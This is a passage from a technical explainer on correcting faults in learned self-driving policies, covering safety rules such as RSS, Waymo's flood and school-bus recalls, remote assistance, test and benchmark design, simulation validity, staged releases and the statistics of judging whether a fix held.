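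The results from Lu and colleagues allow a rough comparison between changing the training data and changing the objective. Training behaviour cloning on only the hardest 10% of scenes cut failures in the hardest 1% from 9.74% to 5.79%, with almost no loss of route progress. This required a difficulty classifier trained on about 86,000 scenes labelled by people. Keeping all the scenes and adding a reward to the objective cut failures to 3.72%, but required a simulator and closed-loop training. Doing both gave the lowest failure rate, 2.59%, but reduced route progress to 87.6%.

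When a car makes rolling stops, the correct action is clear and easy to label, so correcting the training data usually takes less work as a first attempt. The case for training with a reward is stronger when a car merges badly, because the right moment to go depends on how other drivers respond, and a recording shows only how they responded to what the human driver did.

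## When is a rule or an operating limit a better fix than retraining?

If the developer retrains the policy, cars keep driving with the fault until the new policy is ready. A developer who can't wait that long can leave the policy as it is and restrict the car's behaviour instead. The developer can add a check that rejects or alters planned paths that break a written rule, or set an operating limit on where and when the car drives. The car can also stop and send a question to a remote human, who confirms the plan or chooses a different one.

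For rolling stops, only the check makes much sense. Avoiding every junction with a stop sign would rule out most trips, and asking a person at each one would take a very large staff.

### A rule for following distance

Mobileye's safety rules, RSS (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety), show how exact a check can be. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) builds the model from four common-sense rules: keep a safe distance from the car in front, leave others room when moving sideways, don't insist on right of way, and be careful where something may be hidden. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. They can't guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

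For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car, $v_f$ the speed of the front car, and $\rho$ the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might accelerate at up to $a_{\text{accel}}$. It then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The bracket with a plus sign turns a negative result into zero.

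Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the parameter values to regulators, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at the initial speed.

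| Change to the example | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 22.0 m |
| Front car is doing 15 m/s | 51.3 m |
| Front car is standing still | 65.4 m |

This rule leaves the policy's driving unchanged while the gap is large enough. When the gap is too small, the car has to finish responding within $\rho$ and then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. This works for any policy and any cause of tailgating, whether the policy copied impatient drivers or reacted to a misleading cue, and it still works after retraining. But the required gap depends heavily on the chosen parameters, and assuming stronger brakes nearly halves it.

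### When perception misses the object

The guarantee covers only planning mistakes, because the check relies on the perception system for the front car's speed and the gap. If the system doesn't detect the front car, there is no gap to check. If it reports the front car's speed as 20 m/s when the true speed is 15 m/s, the check accepts a gap of 40.4 metres, but the formula requires 51.3 metres at the true speed.

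Late detection causes a different problem. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s when it first detects a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. It travels 10 metres before it starts braking at 4 m/s², as the rule requires, and hits the vehicle at about 45 km/h. Harder braking could prevent this crash, but the rule took effect too late to guarantee that the car would avoid it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors as a separate problem, which developers can measure on recordings because what the sensors detect depends little on how the car drives. Their rule about hidden areas makes the car slow down beside a parked van that could hide a child, but it doesn't help when the network fails to detect a child in plain view.

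This is a particular problem for end-to-end systems, which may output a path without any list of objects to check it against. The developer has to make the network output objects as well, as Waymo does, or add a separate perception system. A separate system can catch an object that the driving network misses, but the check fails if the separate system misses it too. It also adds to the cost and complexity that Wayve's Alex Kendall objects to.

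### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* describes what appears to be the same incident, in San Antonio, Texas, where the water swept the car into a creek.

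Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), defines the defect as slowing but not stopping for a potentially impassable flooded lane on higher-speed roads. Perception had therefore at least partly worked, but the response was wrong. The filing gives no cause, so readers can't tell whether the fault was in a learned component or in written code.

On the day of the incident, Waymo tightened the weather conditions under which its cars could drive and changed their maps, to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The limits applied to all 3,791 driving systems covered by the recall, which Waymo's Safety Board approved four days after the incident. Waymo described the limits as an interim remedy and said it was developing the final one. NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded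 Roadway* (2026), marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report describing it.

The limits failed in Atlanta on 20 May, a month after Waymo introduced them. An empty car got stuck in floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, none of Waymo's internal triggers had taken effect either.

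Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was in another Waymo car that day. She told AJC (2026) that it got stuck three times and that a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first pulled over in a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. It then drove onto a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it chose the lane with more water, while cars in the other lane got through more easily.

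These incidents show two gaps in the limits. A weather limit works only if a warning comes before the flooding, and this storm developed too quickly for that. The limits were also designed for higher-speed roads, not for places like a church car park. A burst water main would be even harder to handle, because no forecast would predict it. AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to one and got no answer.

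Waymo then imposed a much broader limit, suspending all service in the affected cities of Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had already been suspended since late April. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also lists Nashville.

San Francisco flooded on 18 November 2026. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record's incident registry, reports that Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and paused service at around 11 a.m. By then some cars had stalled. St. Clair (2026) reports in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* that, as the next storm approached, Waymo agreed to pause service from 23 November, before the rain arrived.

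As of early December 2026, no amended report describing a final software remedy for the flood recall appears to be public. Waymo's construction-zone recall also began with an operating limit, but a software update followed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* describes better recognition of construction zones and lower speeds near them. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company has since withdrawn it again.

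### Asking a remote human

A remote human can judge situations that nobody wrote a rule for, and in Atlanta remote agents got Knudsen's car out of the water. But floods and power cuts affect many cars at once, which weakens this fix.

Suppose 20 agents each need two minutes per question, so together they can answer 600 an hour. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends one question every two hours, the agents receive 500 an hour and can keep up. If a power cut then makes every car send a question from a dark traffic light every five minutes, the agents receive 12,000 an hour, twenty times what they can answer.

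Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) quotes a San Francisco Chronicle report that 1,600 Waymo vehicles stalled in the city in December 2025 because they needed human confirmation before crossing junctions without working lights. Hundreds of requests overwhelmed the system. In the November flood, it took three specialists half an hour to move one car into the right-hand lane. Remote staff can also give the wrong answer, as one did about a school bus in Austin.

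### The case for rules

The clearest advantage of a rule or operating limit is speed. Waymo's flood limits reached every affected car on the day of the incident, while its final remedy was still unpublished more than seven months later. Tesla likewise ended its cars' deliberate rolling stops by switching off the function.

A rule is also easier to check than a network. An engineer can calculate what the following-distance rule requires at any speed and test whether the software does it. In contrast, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that demonstrating a fatality rate of one per billion hours statistically would take roughly thirty billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. A proof about a rule still holds after the driving policy changes, as long as the rule overrides the policy when they conflict and the rule's assumptions are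 true.

A rule lets a company state in advance what its cars will and won't do. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that matching human accident statistics is necessary but not enough, and that the company should also be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Mobileye sells systems built around such rules, but the argument doesn't depend on RSS, its particular set of rules. After a crash, a regulator can compare the car's behaviour with a published rule much more easily than with a network's parameters.

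### The case against

Rules can conflict with each other. On 18 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it blocked one of the only passable lanes, and the Chronicle reported that other drivers had to swerve into deeper water to get around it. It is not public whether a written rule or a learned policy stopped the car, but a rule against entering floodwater would conflict with a rule against blocking traffic in this situation. Designers can rank rules in advance, but only for the conflicts they think of. RSS, for example, requires a car with a green light to brake for one running a red, if it has time.

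Rules also interrupt sensible driving. Suppose a fleet approaches standing water 1,000 times in a storm, and the water is too deep in ten of those cases. The detector flags nine of the ten, along with 5% of the harmless puddles. A rule to stop at every flag would keep nine cars out of deep water, but about 50 of its 59 stops would be needless, and one car would still drive in. A less sensitive detector would cause fewer needless stops but miss more deep water. One San Francisco passenger described a 90-minute ride in which the car pulled over more than ten times.

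The objection most specific to learned systems is that a check hides the fault from the people training the policy. If the check turns every planned rolling stop into a full stop, the cars drive well, complaints end, and nothing seen on the road prompts anyone to correct the policy. The simulated controller in Zhu and colleagues' experiments may have masked flaws in the models' plans in the same way.

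A check can also put the policy in situations it has never learned to handle. After the check stops the car at the line, a policy trained on rolling stops may not pull away. The developer then needs another rule to get the car moving, like the one TakeAD kept.

### Holding the fault while retraining proceeds

Most of these objections are weaker if the rule is a temporary measure to protect people during retraining. The developer records every path the rule rejects. Each rejected path that would have rolled through a stop sign is a labelled example of the fault, from a situation the policy itself got into. The rule also supplies the correction, as it did for the inserted stop signs in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

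The number of rejections also measures progress. If the check rejects 300 of every 1,000 approaches before retraining and 10 afterwards, the policy has improved, even though passengers saw full stops throughout. The developer should also run the new policy in simulation with the check switched off. If the check is on during training, each rejection should carry a penalty. Otherwise, the policy can earn full reward while relying on the check to stop the car. Once rejections are rare, the check can stay as a backstop with little effect on ordinary driving.

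Operating limits can deprive a company of the examples it needs for retraining, because a car that stays out of the rain records no floods. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told TTNews that Waymo needs data on these situations, which probably means a lot of driving, some of it perhaps manual and supervised. He thought the May pause was the right short-term response, but said "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". A company that limits where its cars drive therefore needs another source of examples in the meantime, such as supervised drives in heavy rain, staged floods on closed ground or simulation.

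## How can a developer test before release that a fix generalises?

Suppose a developer has retrained a policy that used to drive past stopped school buses, the fault that led NHTSA to investigate Waymo. In a simulated replay of the incident, the new policy stops. It may have learned to stop for school buses, or only for that bus on that street. The developer needs separate evidence for three claims:

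- The recorded incident no longer recurs.
- The car also stops in similar scenes, with other buses on other streets.
- The car follows the underlying rule in scenes unlike any in its training data.

### A test for each claim

To test the first claim, the developer rebuilds the incident in a closed-loop simulator and runs the new policy many times, with small changes to the car's starting position and speed. One successful run proves little, because a policy that stops when the car starts 40 metres from the bus may still drive past when the car starts 45 metres away. Even if every run succeeds, the result supports only the first claim, because the incident is usually in the training data by then.

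Testing the second claim takes held-out scenarios. If the developer sets aside every tenth scene at random, near-copies of the test scenes stay in the training set. It is better to hold out whole categories:

| Feature | Used in training | Kept for testing |
|---|---|---|
| City | Austin, Phoenix | Atlanta |
| Bus | Long bus with a bonnet | Short bus, flat-fronted bus |
| Lighting | Daylight | Low sun, dusk, rain at night |
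| Car's approach | From behind, from the front | From a side street |

Each of the four features can be familiar or held out, which gives 16 combinations. The developer should test all of them, because a policy may recognise a flat-fronted bus at noon and a familiar bus at dusk but miss a flat-fronted bus at dusk. With 50 scenes per combination, the full test requires 800 scenes.

A policy that stopped beside every bus would pass all 800 scenes. Each scene therefore needs a partner with the same street, bus and traffic, but with the red lights off and the stop arm folded, where the car should pass carefully. The developer counts a pair as correct only if the car stops when the signals are on and continues when they are off. If a policy stops in 95 of 100 scenes with the signals on, but also in 30 of their 100 partners, it gets between 65 and 70 pairs right.

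The third claim is about the rule itself, so the developer first lists what the rule depends on. The lights and the stop arm matter, but the bus's paint and manufacturer do not. In most US states, oncoming drivers may continue if a median separates them from the bus, so adding a median can change the correct decision from stopping to continuing, even though the bus looks the same. Other tests can apply the rule in new situations, such as when a bus is stopped just over the crest of a hill. A policy that changes its decision when the paint changes has not learned the rule, but no finite set of scenes can prove that a policy has learned it.

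### Small changes to familiar scenes

Current research models often fail this kind of test. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests models on 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator and averages each model's results over three runs. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other has the same road and traffic with one deliberate change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.

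| Model | Success on standard routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 (receives exact object positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Across the seven learned models tested, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. The expert program's results show that the changed routes are solvable.

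Some of the failures show which cue a model had relied on. TransFuser++ normally got past some roadworks, but its combined score fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the sign, even though the model was given the exact position of every object. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 yielded less reliably when an ordinary car, rather than an emergency vehicle, took their right of way. A policy could likewise learn to stop for school buses by relying on something that merely accompanies them.

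A bad score can also result from harmless behaviour. When the researchers partly covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalised. A developer therefore has to watch the failed runs before deciding what to retrain.

The models coped best with distractions they should ignore, such as roadworks in another lane, though SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower there. They did worst when the change required behaviour they had rarely seen, such as stopping and waiting at a completely blocked road. Stopping for a school bus is closer to the second group, because the lane ahead may be clear.

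### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test scenes gets into training, so that the test partly measures what the policy remembers. Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that driving benchmarks in CARLA typically test models on scenarios they trained on. For example, Bench2Drive tests 44 types of scenario, and *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts 44 types in the benchmark's official training set too.

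The risk is greatest when a developer generates both training and test scenes from the same failure. Suppose ten cars have driven past stopped buses, and a video generator makes 100 variations of each incident. If the developer randomly puts 800 of the 1,000 videos into training and tests on the other 200, almost every test video will have about 80 variations of the same incident in the training set. These share a street, a bus and a way of computing the correct path. They also share the generator's faults, so the policy might learn to stop for an odd shimmer around the stop arm. The test therefore measures only how the policy handles ten incidents it has already seen.

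The developer can address this by dividing the incidents before generating any scenes. Eight can supply training scenes and two can supply test scenes. The test scenes should include some real recordings, and the generated ones should preferably come from a different generator. The developer can then compare the policy's results on new variations of the eight training incidents with its results on the two unseen incidents. Much worse results on the unseen incidents suggest that the policy has memorised the training ones, although two incidents are too few to measure the gap precisely.

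Test data can also leak through the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, advises keeping test data separate from the data used to train or calibrate both the policy and the simulator. A learned simulator trained on the test recordings may reproduce those scenes unusually well, so the test may overstate how realistic the simulator is on other scenes.

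Engineers can also leak information from the test. If they study each failed test scene and add similar ones to training, the test gradually becomes part of the training set. Choosing the best of many candidates by test score has a milder effect. If ten retrained policies are no better than the old one, there is about a one in five chance that at least one will look significantly better on the same test. A developer can limit both problems by keeping a final set of scenes that engineers don't inspect and using it only for the version they intend to release.

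### Regression suites and paired comparison

A regression suite is a fixed collection of scenes that each new version has to drive before release. It should include past incidents and a random sample of ordinary driving. For the school-bus fix, it also needs scenes where the system might wrongly apply the new behaviour, such as city buses at bus stops, parked delivery vans and fire engines with flashing lights.

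The old and new policies should drive the same scenes, so that the developer can compare the results scene by scene. Suppose an update fixes 40 of 1,000 held-out scenes and breaks 15. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the 55 scenes whose result changed:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-15)^2}{40+15} = \frac{625}{55} \approx 11.4$$

Here $b$ is the number of scenes the update fixed and $c$ the number it broke. If the update made no difference overall, a changed scene would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, and a value this large would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The gain of about 2.5 percentage points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

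Comparing the two policies scene by scene on the same scenes makes the evidence much stronger. If the old policy passed 800 scenes and the new one 825, chance could easily explain the difference when the developer treats the totals as coming from different scenes.

An engineer still has to review each of the 15 broken scenes and decide whether the release can go ahead, because McNemar's test counts every change equally. The update could have fixed 40 hesitations and caused 15 collisions. If several of the broken scenes have something in common, such as a bus at a bus stop, the update has probably introduced a systematic fault.

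The calculation also assumes that the scenes are independent. If all 40 fixed scenes are variations of one junction, the developer has good evidence about that junction and little about any other. Randomness in the simulator may also change some results even when the policy stays the same. Running the old policy twice on the same scenes shows how many. Codevilla and colleagues found that two networks trained on identical data can drive quite differently, so a significant result shows that this new network is better on these scenes, but not that the new training data made it better.

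### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Developers would need far less simulation if they could trust open-loop scores. Three recent studies measured how closely these scores track closed-loop results in simulators.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for systems tested on both Bench2Drive and NAVSIM, the benchmark family that includes navtest and navhard. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compares NAVSIM scores with the results of running 83 planners in the nuPlan simulator. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tests 82 variants of one CARLA model and proposes a measure that gives more weight to errors in scenes where the model is uncertain.

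| Study | Systems | Open-loop score | Strength of correlation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Distance from the human path | 0.36 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 | NAVSIM, version 1 | 0.90 |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 | One-stage NAVSIM-style score | 0.83 |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 | NAVSIM, version 2 | 0.89 |
| Aich and colleagues | 82 | Best earlier measure | 0.61 |
| Aich and colleagues | 82 | Error weighted by uncertainty | 0.69 |

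Distance from the human path is a poor guide to how well a system drives in closed loop. The published correlation is 0.36, but the true value may be even weaker, because the figures that Wang and colleagues list for the seven systems give 0.14. Similarly, *DriveE2E* reports that the model VAD planned the paths closest to the recorded ones, but UniAD drove best in closed loop.

NAVSIM's scores correlate much better with closed-loop results because they also include collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. But the correlation of 0.90 comes from only eight systems, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.98. SafeDrive, the system with the best collision score, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving, but they also write that the version of the benchmark they used counts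 slow driving separately, so this can't be the whole explanation.

A score that correlates highly across many systems may also be unreliable for evaluating a single update. The 83 planners ranged from simple ones that ignore traffic to versions of PDM-Closed, one of the best planners in that simulator, and almost any sensible score can distinguish them. A developer wants to compare two versions of the same policy that differ mainly in how they treat school buses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation within one design could be higher or lower than the one they found across designs.

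Open-loop scores are still useful for rejecting bad candidates with little computation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends supporting any claim with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts.

### What three benchmarks measure

Bench2Drive has five short routes for each of its 44 scenario types. *Addressing the Fundamental Barriers towards End-to-End Driving in Simulation* (Nguyen, 2025) tested one system on three CARLA benchmarks. The system scored 95 on Bench2Drive, 62 on the longer routes of Longest6 v2, and 5 on the validation routes in Town13.

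Part of this drop comes from the scoring. Under Bench2Drive's penalties, a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre keeps 60% of its score on a one-kilometre route, but only 0.2% over twelve kilometres. Nguyen also argues that the long routes penalise some reasonable driving, for example by ending the test when the car misses a motorway exit. Even so, a score of 95 on short routes doesn't mean a policy is ready for long ones.

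A complete fix for one kind of fault may barely change the overall success rate. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports success for each scenario type separately, and most planners still struggle with roadworks, junctions without traffic lights and yielding to emergency vehicles. If an updated planner completes all five routes of one type where it previously completed none, its overall success rate rises by only 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that the driving score of an unchanged model varies by about 5 points between runs.

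The benchmark's own software can also do some of the driving. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes replaces the model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. When they switched this override off and tested two models on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A car that ignored its cameras, drove at a constant speed and steered towards the route points scored 48.6. Ten routes is a small sample, but UniAD's drop is very large. A developer who leaves the override on could easily credit a retrained policy with a recovery that the controller made.

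Bench2Drive's comfort measure has a different fault. It divides each drive into one-second pieces, and a stationary car passes every piece. Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors and measured comfort by distance instead, the correlation fell to 0.06. With the original measure, a school-bus update that left cars stuck behind parked buses would appear to improve comfort.

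NAVSIM version 2 uses real recordings and needs much less computing than ordinary closed-loop simulation. The policy plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene, then plans again from several rendered positions near where the human driver ended up. Scores from the positions closest to the end of its first plan count most. This takes about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for eight seconds of closed-loop simulation. The method tests whether a policy can recover from a small deviation, but not what happens as errors build up over a whole drive.

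In March 2026, the best sensor-based system on NAVSIM's navhard leaderboard, DrivoR, scored 54.5 out of 100. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed, which receives exact positions, scored 56.6, and a car that kept a constant speed scored 11.4. The scoring ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This avoids penalising a car for crossing the centre line to get round an obstacle, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide real failures. If a developer applied this rule to a school-bus test, the policy would not be penalised for passing the bus in scenes where the human driver had also passed it.

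HUGSIM reconstructs recorded scenes in 3D, so the car can leave the recorded path and receive new camera images from wherever it goes. According to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, however, its score is still based on the path the model predicts at each step instead of the path the car drives. A policy like the one Zhu and colleagues found, which kept planning to slow down but hardly did so, could therefore score well even as it drove past the bus.

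### Does simulation predict the road?

A simulator can mislead a developer in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the policy fails in simulation but would succeed on the road, and engineers waste time on a fault in the simulator. False confidence, the more dangerous error, occurs when the policy passes in simulation but fails on the road.

To measure both errors, the developer needs to run the same scenes in simulation and with a real car. Suppose a team stages 40 school-bus scenes on a closed track. The policy passes 30 in both settings, fails four in both, fails five only in simulation, and fails one only on the track. The results match in 85% of the scenes, but the simulation missed one of the five failures that occurred on the track.

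Few researchers have made comparisons this complete. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but reducing the gap does not show that what remains is harmless. Only 61 studies measured more than one of sensor output, system behaviour, vehicle motion and the safety of the outcome, and three measured all four. Only eight studies in the review's comparison of system designs concerned end-to-end systems.

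Planners seem to perform about as well on simulated camera images as on real ones. *RealEngine* (2025) gave two planners real and simulated sensor data for the same scenes, and their scores on the two differed by about 1%. In a similar comparison by Cao and colleagues, a planner trained only on real images scored 62.3 on real views and 61.0 on rendered versions of them, even though it recognised roads and vehicles less accurately in the rendered versions. Its score fell to 44.2 when it had to plan from new positions, which suggests that unfamiliar positions hurt its performance more than rendered images did. Both comparisons used short open-loop plans, so they don't show whether a whole simulated drive would end the same way as a real one.

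Evidence from real driving is more limited. Aich and colleagues found that their uncertainty measure also correlated with driving quality in small robotic vehicles, but on longer outdoor routes a simpler error measure correlated more strongly with the driving score. Aidla (2022), in *Comparing Output Modalities in End-to-End Driving*, used a full-size car because earlier offline and simulator results had predicted real performance poorly. Those tests covered about 120 km of gravel rally track, and the safety driver took over if another vehicle appeared. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, reports that policies trained in a learned simulator worked in a real product, but they controlled only the steering and a human supervised them.

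The van trial by Luo and colleagues gives one reason for caution about closed-loop simulation. The version that did best in simulation did worse on the track than one that had ranked lower, although five attempts each are too few to establish which is better.

Even an imperfect simulator can reduce the number of real tests a developer needs. *Sim2Val* (2025) combines a small number of scenes that a system has driven both in simulation and in reality with a much larger number of simulated ones:

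$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y} - c\,(\bar{x}_{\text{paired}} - \bar{x}_{\text{all}})$$

In this formula, $\bar{y}$ is the average real result, $\bar{x}_{\text{paired}}$ is the average simulated result for the same scenes, and $\bar{x}_{\text{all}}$ is the average over all the simulated scenes. If the paired scenes happened to be easy, $\bar{x}_{\text{paired}}$ will be better than $\bar{x}_{\text{all}}$, and the formula lowers the estimate of real performance. The constant $c$ sets the size of the correction. With plentiful simulation and the best choice of $c$, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results. If $\rho$ is 0.9, 19 paired tests are as informative as 100 real tests alone, but if $\rho$ is 0.3, the developer still needs 91 paired tests.

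The paired scenes must be representative of the other scenes. A team that stages only dry, level streets doesn't learn how well the simulator represents a bus on a wet hill. The developer may also have to repeat some of the comparison after retraining, because the new policy may be sensitive to a simulator flaw that didn't affect the old one.

### Searching for failures

Most simulated driving is uneventful, so developers try to make dangerous events more common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous moves when these were most likely to expose a weakness. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than reproducing ordinary traffic. They tracked how much more often each move happened than in real traffic, so they could still estimate the natural crash rate.

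The correction works as follows. Suppose a child runs out from behind a stopped bus in one of every 100,000 encounters, and the developer raises this to one in ten. In 1,000 simulated encounters, a child runs out 100 times and the car hits the child five times. Each collision then counts as one ten-thousandth of a collision, because the event was 10,000 times more common than in reality. The estimated rate is

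$$\frac{5 \times 10^{-4}}{1{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

or one collision in two million encounters. Without the acceleration, the developer would have to simulate about two million encounters to see a single one.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the one-in-100,000 figure. If children run out ten times as often, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate. The simulator must also include children appearing from behind a bus, or the search will never find this collision.

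Many newer methods look for failures without estimating how often they happen. MultiSim, one of the methods that Lambertenghi and colleagues discuss, searches across several simulators. This could help filter out failures caused by a quirk of one simulator, but agreement among simulators does not prove that a real car would fail. Search methods are good at finding scenes for the next round of training, but a developer can't turn the share of failures they find into a rate on the road, because the search selects for difficult scenes. If a search finds no failures, either the policy is good or the search was poor. Running the same search on the old policy, which has a known fault, helps to tell which.

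### Running the new policy silently

Before letting the new policy control a car, the developer can run it in shadow mode while the old policy drives, and record where their plans differ. This tests the new policy with real buses, real weather and the car's own cameras, at almost no added risk.

Most of the work is sorting the differences. If the policies each produce ten plans a second and differ significantly in one plan out of 1,000, each car produces 36 differences an hour. The developer has to group these and rank them by likely consequences before people can review them.

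If both policies plan to drive past a stopped bus, comparing their plans will not expose the error. The developer therefore also needs an independent way to find stopped buses, such as a separate detector or a person searching the recordings.

A silent trial is also an open-loop test of the new policy. If the old policy stops for the bus, the developer can see whether the new one would have started to brake, but not where it would have stopped or whether it would have pulled away too early. If the new policy's network takes the car's recent motion as an input, that motion comes from the old policy's driving. The network may plan to stay stopped only because the old policy has already stopped the car. To learn more, the developer can reconstruct the scene and let the new policy drive on from the point where the two disagreed.

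### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets the new policy drive but limits how many people a fault can affect. The developer might start by staging encounters with buses on a closed track, move to public roads with a safety driver, then update a small part of the driverless fleet, and finally the rest. Before each stage, the developer should decide what result would stop the release and keep the old version ready to reinstall. If the old version has a dangerous fault of its own, the developer also has to be ready to restore any rule or operating limit that contained it.

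If a partial release updates only the cars in a quiet suburb, a low rate of incidents may be due to the suburb rather than the update. The developer can compare updated and non-updated cars more fairly by assigning the update at random among cars that work in the same area at the same hours. This still doesn't show how the policy behaves in a city where none of the updated cars drive.

Small stages also produce few rare events. If the fleet drives two million miles a week and meets a stopped school bus once every 50,000 miles, as assumed earlier, the whole fleet would have 40 encounters a week, but 5% of it would have only two. A safety driver reduces the information further by taking over before anyone knows whether the car would have stopped. The developer should therefore decide when to move to the next stage by counting encounters instead of days, because an update released at the start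 of the summer holidays could otherwise go through every stage without meeting a stopped school bus.

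## Have fixes held on public roads, and how much driving does it take to know?

After a staged release, the updated software runs on every car in the fleet, and the developer has to judge from how the cars drive in ordinary traffic whether the fault is gone. Waymo's cars have twice repeated a behaviour that a recall was meant to correct. They kept passing stopped school buses after an update in November 2025, and kept entering closed freeway lanes after another in June 2026. Faults like these are rare enough that a few weeks without one after an update could easily be luck.

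### What a quiet spell shows

Suppose a fault happens at random, on average $\lambda$ times a week. The probability of seeing none in $T$ weeks is $e^{-\lambda T}$. When a developer has seen none, the 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of $\lambda$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

After ten quiet weeks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 a week, or about one event every three weeks.

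According to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the school district in Austin, Texas, the company's cars were illegally passing the district's stopped buses 1.5 times a week on average. At that rate, two weeks would pass without a violation 5% of the time even if Waymo changed nothing. Two quiet weeks are therefore only just evidence of any improvement. To show that the rate has fallen by 90%, the upper limit has to come down to 0.15 a week, which takes 20 quiet weeks. Each violation during the wait makes it longer:

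| Violations since the fix | Upper limit on the rate | Weeks needed to show a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/T | 20 |
| 1 | 4.7/T | 32 |
| 2 | 6.3/T | 42 |
| 3 | 7.8/T | 52 |

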